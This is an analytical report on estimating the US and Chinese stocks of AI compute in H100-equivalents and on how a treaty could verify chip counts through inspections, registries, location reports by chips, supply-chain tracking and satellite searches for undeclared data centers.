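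| Part of China's compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) | ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | CSIS (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned: foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.46 million (0.40–0.57) | 2.7 million |
| Domestically made: Huawei | 0.70 million | 0.70 million | 1.9 million |
| Domestically made: other Chinese companies | Not counted | 0.20 million | Not counted |
| Smuggled | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6) | 0.45 million (0.19–1.35) | Not counted |
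| Rented abroad | Not counted | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8) | Not counted |
| Total | 1.16 million, or 1.82 million with smuggled chips | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8) | 4.6 million |

Converting the CSIS count to H100-equivalents removes most of its disagreement with Epoch AI. Using the average weights that Epoch AI's data imply for each group of chips, CSIS's 4.6 million chips come to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The two still differ because CSIS expected more chips of every kind. For example, it counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, while the ChinaTalk article gives about 240,000. CSIS also assumed that deliveries would go as planned. But Washington began requiring licenses for H20s in April 2025, and Beijing later restricted their import, so China probably received about 1.5 million H20s rather than the 1.9 million CSIS expected.

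ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million is probably too wide. Its low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the low and high ends for the four parts (legal imports, Chinese production, smuggling and rental). That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, a rough calculation gives about 2.2 million to 4 million. However, more than a third of the median is rented compute, which ChinaTalk calls "the mother of all uncertainties".

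A second article with the same title, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by Nick Corvino, tried to check the total by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. Corvino estimated that all inference for Chinese companies and government bodies would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 percent, which gave 431,000. He then added 128,000 for training, for a total of 558,000. He estimated the training figure starting from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which he raised by half because he suspected underreporting.

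He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips available to China are in use at any moment, since others are in transit, in newly built clusters or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million. This closely matches the supply count, although the two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the total depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which comes from conversations and common estimates. At 30 percent the total is 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it is 5.6 million.

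Corvino's demand estimate also can't show whether the rented chips exist. Without them, ChinaTalk's supply count falls to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which could do all the work he estimates if 31 percent of them were busy. That share is barely outside the range he considers plausible.

The Chinese government may have its own figure. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. The higher number is close to Epoch AI's total with smuggled chips, but outsiders do not know which chips the officials counted.

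### What the spread does to the ratio

The ratio of the American stock to the Chinese stock depends mostly on what counts as Chinese. The table below uses the same American figure throughout, 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which is the total for all the named American owners.

| What counts as Chinese | Chinese total (H100-equivalents) | American total divided by Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.16 million | 13.5 |
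| The same, plus other Chinese-made chips | 1.37 million | 11.5 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips at Epoch AI's low end | 1.66 million | 9.5 |
| The same, with smuggled chips at the median | 2.03 million | 7.7 |
| The same, with smuggled chips at the high end | 2.97 million | 5.3 |
| Smuggled chips at the median, plus rented chips | 3.05 million | 5.1 |

The fourth row is close to the seven-to-one ratio in Epoch AI's customs data, which cover chips by location and should therefore include many smuggled chips. If rented chips count as Chinese, a treaty should also subtract them from their owners' totals. Subtracting all of them from the American total would lower the last ratio only from 5.1 to 4.8.

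The ratio between the stocks is much more sensitive to errors in the smaller one. An error of 1 million H100-equivalents in the American total would move the 7.7 in the fourth row up or down by about 0.5, while the same error in the Chinese total could lower it to 5.2 or raise it to 15. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a comparison between two companies' holdings can be more reliable than either number alone when both depend on an estimate of Nvidia's total sales, since an error in that estimate affects both. This helps little when comparing the United States and China, because much of the Chinese total comes from separate evidence about Huawei and smuggling.

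The ratio has probably risen since these estimates were made. If American holdings grew 2.6-fold in 2026, like the world's compute, and Chinese companies added only Huawei's expected output, the ratio in the first row would rise from 13.5 to about 20. New Chinese imports, legal or smuggled, would reduce it.

### What company records would settle

Access to company records would remove most of the error in the American total. Nvidia's shipment counts would prevent mistakes like the one recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, where a bug in the computer model set prices too high and so undercounted chips. Server makers' invoices would show who finally bought each chip, which would replace the analysts' guesses about Microsoft or Oracle and reveal many of the unidentified owners. Delivery and installation records would distinguish chips in use from chips in warehouses. Nvidia alone held $21 billion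 of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals.

Disclosure can greatly narrow estimates of chip stocks. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and has published its GPU count, and the ends of Epoch AI's interval for its stock are only 7 percent apart, whereas the top of the interval for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom.

Records from Chinese companies would also show how many chips Huawei and its competitors have made and sold. Cloud companies could disclose how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, but none of the four largest American providers would tell ChinaTalk when it asked.

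Inspectors could know exactly how many Ascend chips exist and still disagree about China's total compute. A rule that accepted only floating-point arithmetic would count each 910C as 0.4 H100-equivalents. That would reduce the Chinese stock by about 240,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what Epoch AI counts as legally owned. The treaty would have to specify how much each chip counts.

Smuggling would remain the largest source of error, because smugglers falsify the records. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse the seller's employees, and the invoices would have named a front company as the buyer. Inspectors can still detect such a scheme by comparing the records with something physical. Prosecutors say the front company had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. The gap at Megaspeed was between the number of chips imported and the number at its sites. Both comparisons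 require inspectors to already know about the buyer, and neither shows where the missing chips went.

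## Confirming declared chips and tracking new ones

Company records can show how many chips a country's firms have made and bought, but a treaty partner would want to compare those records with the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a way to do this with existing technology. Inspectors would check a random sample of the declared chips, cameras would watch the chips between visits, and a registry would record every later sale or move.

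Nuclear inspectors have used versions of all these steps. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles.

### Declaring chips by site

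Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their long-range missiles and bombers twice a year. Each missile had its own identifier, which inspectors at a base could check against the list.

A declaration of chips could follow the same pattern. The state would give the address and owner of each site, and the model, serial number and rack of each chip.

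Scher and Thiergart would also register data centers that hold no AI chips but could house them later. One possible threshold they suggest is a power draw of 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. The world has thousands to tens of thousands of data centers that large, but inspectors might never need to visit most of them.

Compiling the first list of chips would also be a large job, because millions already exist and nobody tracks them centrally. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute presumably already record serial numbers, since they have to send failed chips back to the maker, so listing their chips would be easier. Small cloud companies and universities would take longer.

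A state could encrypt its declaration before handing it over, then reveal a site's entries only when inspectors choose that site. This would avoid giving an enemy a list of targets. Because inspectors would already have the encrypted list, the state could not change an entry after learning that they were coming. Researchers proposed this method for nuclear declarations in 2019.

### How many chips to check

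Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. Suppose that a share p of the listed chips is missing or false, where "false" means that the chip is not the one on the list. A chip chosen at random is then genuine with probability 1 − p. If inspectors choose n chips at random from a long list, the probability that all n are genuine, so that they find nothing wrong, is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad entry, this must be no more than 0.05:

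n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 1 percent of the entries are bad, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005, or 298.1, so inspectors need 299 checks. The number rises quickly as the discrepancy gets smaller:

| Share of listed chips missing or false | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95 percent confidence, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by p. The length of the list hardly affects this number, so 299 checks work as well for 5 million chips as for 100,000.

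But 1 percent of a large stock is a lot of compute. One percent of American companies' 15.7 million H100-equivalents is about 157,000, and 1 percent of the 1.16 million that Chinese companies legally own is about 12,000. To catch a gap of 10,000 H100-equivalents on either side, the treaty partners would need about 4,700 checks in the United States and 346 in China, assuming every chip is an H100. Equal inspection quotas would therefore let the side with more chips hide more of them.

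The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors can reach any chip on the list. Suppose a country declares 1 million identical chips at 100 sites, 10,000 at each, and 10,000 of them are missing. If 100 are missing from each site, inspectors can check 30 chips at each of 10 sites and have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If all 10,000 are missing from one site, the same 300 checks have only a 10 percent chance, because the inspectors have to pick that site. Randomly choosing 299 chips from the whole list gives a 95 percent chance in either case, but inspectors would have to visit about 95 of the 100 sites.

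If inspectors visited 10 random sites every quarter, they would need 29 rounds, or more than seven years, for a 95 percent chance of finding the empty site. Inspection effort therefore depends much more on the number of sites than on the number of chips, which is one reason for proposals to gather chips into fewer places.

Each check also has to be reliable. A cheat can copy a serial number onto another part. If inspectors relied on printed numbers and missed half of the false chips, they would need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect a list in which 1 percent of the entries were false. Some chips, including the H100, can provide better proof of identity because they contain a private key, a secret number the chip can use to sign a message. The signature proves which chip it is, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

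No matter how many chips inspectors check from the list, they get no evidence about whether the owner left others off. At a declared site, they can partly check for omissions by choosing racks in the building and looking for those chips on the list. Finding chips at undeclared sites requires other methods.

Inspections also work better when owners cannot prepare for them. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, objects that the American bill mentions "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving incriminating items elsewhere. This is a serious problem for unlisted chips, which an owner could hide in a truck for a day. It is less serious for missing listed chips, because the owner would have to get those same chips back before the inspectors came. Under New START, once inspectors named a site, the host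 had to stop moving missiles there. A similar rule for chips would stop an owner from showing the same ones at two sites in turn.

### Between inspections

An inspection establishes where the chips were on one day. To keep the count accurate after that, inspectors would need to know when a chip enters or leaves. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of the gates, and cameras inside pointed at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Inspectors would probably install the cameras themselves.

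Monitoring at the gates comes from the INF Treaty and from START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the exits of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They only needed to examine vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. A chip fits in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to search people as well as trucks.

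Tamper-evident seals on servers would help where chips rarely move, because a broken seal shows that someone has opened the server. But data centers often open servers to replace failed parts. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a site with 10,000 chips replaces 500 a year, more than one a day. Inspectors would have to treat most broken seals as routine and check them against the repair log and camera footage.

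Some chips will also move legitimately, because owners sell them or open new buildings. In Scher and Thiergart's registry, every sale requires an update with the new owner and location. The rule would work better if sender and receiver both had to report. A chip that left one site in March and hadn't arrived at another by June would then show up in the records without an inspector having to look for it.

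Before inspectors certified a chip's destruction, they would have to confirm that it was the chip on the list. Otherwise, an owner could crush a worthless copy and keep the original running somewhere else. Inspectors can identify a working chip by its key, but for a dead one they would have to examine the silicon, perhaps with X-rays. The destruction itself could be modeled on the INF Treaty, under which the two countries burned, blew up or crushed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

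### Chips that report their own location

A chip could instead prove its location remotely. Servers in known places send it a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the servers time the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

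An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Cables take indirect routes, so reply times give only a rough location and would work poorly near a border. They could distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in Shanghai, but might not distinguish one in northern Vietnam from one in southern China.

The main weakness is that the key could be stolen. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that current chips have no protection designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. The attacker could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer in place of a chip in Shanghai. The method also requires an internet connection, which many military computers lack. Inspectors would have to treat a chip that did not respond as missing until they had seen it.

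Inspections reveal more about an owner than location reports do. Inspectors who walk through a data center learn its exact address and layout, and they may see its cooling, its security and the equipment that links its chips. The owner can cover only some of this. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would limit what inspectors could see on the way in. Location reports show only a chip's rough region and whether it is switched on.

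| | Physical inspection | Location reports from chips |
|---|---|---|
| What it confirms | A listed chip is at a particular site | A listed chip still exists and is in roughly the right region |
| What the other side learns | Address, layout, equipment | Region, times when the chip is online |
| How an owner could cheat | Copied serial numbers, warning of a visit | An extracted key |
| Unlisted chips | Visible at declared sites only | Invisible |

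For a limit on total compute, a rough location would often be enough, because a chip counts toward its owner's total wherever it is. Location reports are therefore better suited to a compute cap than to rules about what a particular data center may do. A treaty could use them to track most chips and reserve on-site inspections for chips that don't report.

A harder problem is that each country may distrust the other's chip makers. Most of the chips reporting to China would be American, and their reports would depend on technology designed by American companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a backdoor, partly because US lawmakers had called for location tracking. Nvidia denied this. The United States would have equal reason to doubt a report from a Huawei chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer, at least at first, to put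 a separate processor next to the chip, in an enclosure that both sides have examined.

### How soon these methods could work

The researchers agree that counting could start long before chips can report on themselves. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each measure would take to design and put in place:

| Measure | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
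| Inspectors checking identifiers and counting chips | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data center gates | Less than 2 years |
| Location reports based on reply times | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |

They expect the separate processor to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Chips with the feature built in would take more than a year to become a large share of the stock, even after factories started making them. They call these quick estimates, have low confidence in them, and assume a political commitment like the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but in many countries at once.

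*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, 2025) covers ways to prove what chips compute. It finds that interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need relatively little preparation, but that features built into chips and devices attached to them can probably be defeated until research advances substantially. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They consider agreements to share AI chips verifiable now, if the supplier accepts some risk of misuse. A limit on chip stocks would need new institutions but, unlike rules on computation, wouldn't have to wait for new hardware.

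The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, may soon provide a large trial. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips, to detect diversion to countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as mechanisms the department could choose. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

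Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 4, 2026) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, which Congress still had to pass.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, although they put nothing in writing. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits.

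These positions are easier to reconcile if they refer to different opponents. Nvidia's software may be enough to catch a reseller who breaks a contract. Scher and Thiergart considered a government willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the system, and software on machines which that government controls would be weak evidence. A trial on commercial buyers would still show how often compliant chips stop reporting, which inspectors would need to know before they could treat missing reports as a warning.

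### From the factory to the data center

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because they come from so few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced processors. A chip designed by Nvidia or Google passes through several bottlenecks before it reaches a customer:

| Step | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | Machines, by serial number and factory |
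| Processor dies | TSMC, in Taiwan | Silicon wafers used, working dies produced |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Stacks sold to each customer |
| Packaging, which joins dies and memory | TSMC | Dies and stacks received, finished chips shipped |
| Server assembly | Several, including Gigabyte and Supermicro | Chips received, servers shipped |

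ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest details on chips. Each machine is about the size of a bus, so it is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment like this could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

Packaging may be the best place to start a chip's record, since the chip first exists as a finished product there. Inspectors can also check the plant's declared output against the parts it receives. Suppose a packaging plant receives 1 million stacks of memory in a quarter, has 40,000 left at the end, and puts eight in each chip. It has used 960,000 stacks, enough for 120,000 chips. If it declares 112,000 finished chips and 5,000 defective ones, 3,000 chips' worth of memory is unaccounted for. Inspectors could ask whether the plant damaged those stacks, miscounted them or built chips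 it did not report.

Most of these steps take place outside the United States and China, so the two countries could not monitor them alone. The United States could ask the Dutch and South Korean governments to cooperate. Taiwan would be harder, because China claims the island and would object to treating its government as a party to a treaty, and Taiwan might refuse to let Chinese officials into TSMC's factories. The two countries could use inspectors from a neutral country, or begin counting American chips when they enter the United States, though the chips would then go untracked until they arrived.

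China's own chips mostly avoid these bottlenecks, because Chinese factories increasingly make both the dies and the memory. Outsiders can observe what these factories import but not what they produce, so counting the chips would require inspectors in the chip and memory factories. Only the Chinese government can let them in.

Export controls make that cooperation more important. The Match Act, another bill attached to the defense package, would further restrict the tools that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China and require US permission to service restricted machines already there. The bill might slow Chinese production, leaving fewer chips to count. But as China replaces foreign tools and parts with its own, fewer foreign suppliers will have records of what its factories buy, and fewer foreign engineers will visit the factories.

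Even a perfect factory count doesn't track chips after they leave. Many delivered chips are still in transit or in storage, where data center cameras would not record them, and smugglers appear to take their chips from this part of the supply chain.

### Megaspeed and custody after sale

Export controls already depend on tracking chips after sale, since buyers promise not to pass them to forbidden destinations. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company at the center of one of the largest suspected diversions, has tested this tracking. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", according to Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026), and no public finding has established that it broke US export rules.

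Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International* reports that The New York Times alleged the company used its Malaysian subsidiary to buy nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and did not describe what the agents found.

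Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported roughly 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. A treaty would make this kind of comparison routine. The other GPUs could have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued. If they were really absent, 37 percent of the imported chips were missing, and seven random checks against a complete list would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But no government had such a list, or the right to inspect every site on it.

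Megaspeed may have kept receiving Nvidia chips after direct sales stopped. Chris McGuire claims that the company kept buying them after Nvidia's ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan account. Shipping records offer some support. Reuters found that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, including H100s and parts from a Gigabyte subsidiary, as The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian police raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request, Find Empty Server Racks* reports. McGuire has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, and the Commerce Department has not answered publicly.

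Indonesian police searched the subsidiary's premises in early 2026 at the request of the FBI. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026) that they found no GPUs, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked. The official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. Nobody has confirmed this independently. But the search shows that an import record doesn't prove anyone installed the chip.

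Malaysia had a similar gap in its controls. Megaspeed's subsidiary there could import chips without a permit, though exporters have needed one since July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysian officials are now investigating whether any of the chips left the country, and Singapore suspects that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If the receiving data center had been required to confirm each serial number on arrival, customs officers would have had an answer within weeks.

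In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. Megaspeed did not disclose how many it owns. An inventory that the owner pays for is useful, but a treaty partner would want to choose which chips to sample itself.

Serial numbers can help trace diverted chips to a known buyer. Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center to a sample unit it had legally sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer, and said it had obtained export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte could trace the serial numbers only after the rack was found, and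 could identify the last buyer it knew of but not who moved the rack to China.

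## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

Inspectors could estimate the number of undeclared chips by subtracting the chips that owners declare from the chips that factories have made, a calculation that nuclear inspectors call a material balance. They could look for the chips by searching for buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

### Chips made minus chips declared

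On any given date, the balance is:

Missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed in front of inspectors − chips declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory start from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a named company. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group, and the other 3.36 million had smaller or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

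They call these units chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, and that count can differ from the number of physical chips inspectors need to find. Inspectors would do better to keep a separate balance of physical chips for each type and convert only the results to H100-equivalents.

The balance is the difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either can exceed the gap inspectors are looking for. Five percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 1.01 million, nearly as much as all the compute Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies. An error of that size is realistic, since double counting Oracle's chips once inflated Epoch AI's total by about as much. With a 5 percent error, inspectors could not tell from the balance whether smugglers had taken the 660,000 H100-equivalents Epoch AI estimates, or none.

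More accurate records would shrink the amount that could go missing unnoticed. The table compares it with the sizes of real data centers, taken from Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*:

| Error in the world total | H100-equivalents | About the same as |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,010,000 | SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by compute |
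| 1% | 202,000 | Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska |
| 0.4% | 81,000 | Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | A site that draws about 10 megawatts |

Factory records could be that accurate, because chips are separate items with serial numbers and a factory can, in principle, count them exactly. Nuclear plants that process material in bulk have to weigh and sample it, which always leaves some measurement error.

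The declared total, which is subtracted from the number of chips sold, is harder to establish. About 4 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chipmaker's immediate customer may be a server assembler, not the company that will use the chips. If owners declared only the chips in their data centers, those 4 million would look missing. Declarations would also have to include chips in warehouses, server factories and in transit.

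A world balance also needs declarations from every country. Under a treaty between only the United States and China, a chip in Malaysia or the Netherlands would be missing from both countries' lists even if neither was hiding it. Sellers' records could show that the chip went to a Malaysian company but not whether it stayed there. For Chinese chips, the United States would depend on Chinese factory counts or its own estimates. If an estimate of Huawei's 2026 output were 20 percent too low, about 180,000 H100-equivalents could go undeclared without leaving a gap in the balance.

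### What a data center shows from outside

Even an accurate balance would not tell inspectors where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well they could search, starting from eight proposals for international AI agreements. Most of the measures in them concern chips that inspectors already monitor, and two of the eight proposals contain no measure for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten then asked how small a site can be before each search method stops working. They measured size in H100-equivalents and assumed about one kilowatt for each:

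| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | How many sites look similar | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Few | Likely |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers above this size | Mostly possible, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 335 and 30,000 data centers above this size | Much harder |
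| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centers above this size, and millions of other businesses | No distinctive sign outside |

The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They gave a 70 percent interval of 335 to 1,325 and warned that they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten start their range for 1,000 H100-equivalents at 1,325, but the figures they use only support starting it at 335.

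Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of an undeclared data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers normally used for much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment similar to that on the roof of a supermarket or office block, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

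The other sign is steady power use. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. An electricity company would notice a new 10-megawatt customer but would not know from the load alone that the customer was running AI.

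The methods also differ in whose permission they need. Governments and companies can photograph a site by satellite without asking anyone. Aircraft take sharper pictures and can view a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace. Power records are available only with the electricity company's help. Intercepted network traffic is weak evidence because the distinctive messages of a training run stay inside the data center. Ground sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment might help with underground sites, but someone must first place them near the suspected building.

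These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say public information is not enough to determine what intelligence agencies could find.

Their limit is really a limit on power and heat, and the compute that fits within it keeps growing. Google's Omaha site shows this well because Epoch AI estimates that each building there has the same power for computing equipment, 79 megawatts:

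| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 38,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 51,000 |

If satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but miss smaller ones, each missed site could hold up to 5,000 H100-equivalents with early-2024 chips and up to 51,000 with the chips Epoch AI expects in 2028. Huawei's Horinger site has about 4,800 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts. A site using Huawei's present chips therefore needs more power than one with the same compute using the latest American chips, which makes it easier to find.

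### How much one satellite classifier can prove

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests on a single computer program for recognizing data centers, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites.

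Four misses are too few to establish the smallest site the program can detect. If it could find half of all small sites, it would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The four sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contained none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Even if the program had recognized 20 out of 20 large sites, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent.

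For some designs, the limit may be well above 10 megawatts. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI chips use more power in less space.

Finding a data center in a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. Suppose inspectors run a program over images of a million large buildings, 100 of which are undeclared data centers. If the program catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it produces a list of about 10,100 buildings, of which 99 percent are false alarms. Power records could shorten the list. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten treat them, a power check that was also wrong 1 percent of the time would leave about 200 buildings. But the evidence is probably not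 fully independent, since a chemical plant may have both large cooling towers and a steady power load. Governments would have better images and more analysts than open-source researchers, but they would also face the problem of false alarms.

### What open-source researchers have mapped

The best evidence of how well a search works comes from researchers without special access. In November 2025, Epoch AI published a map of 13 large American sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated their compute at 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 15 percent of what chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, Epoch AI put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten understated what open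 sources can do because they still used the 15 percent figure in July.

The rest of the world's compute is unmapped but not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says its main gap is data centers below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a significant share of AI compute. That threshold is ten times the limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give, partly because Epoch AI has to find a site before it can recognize it.

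Epoch AI usually starts by reading company announcements, local news, social media and databases, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites they weren't looking for. While searching for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

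Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling equipment. One building in Omaha had seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the calculation gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document. About 80 percent of its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates can be badly wrong when researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

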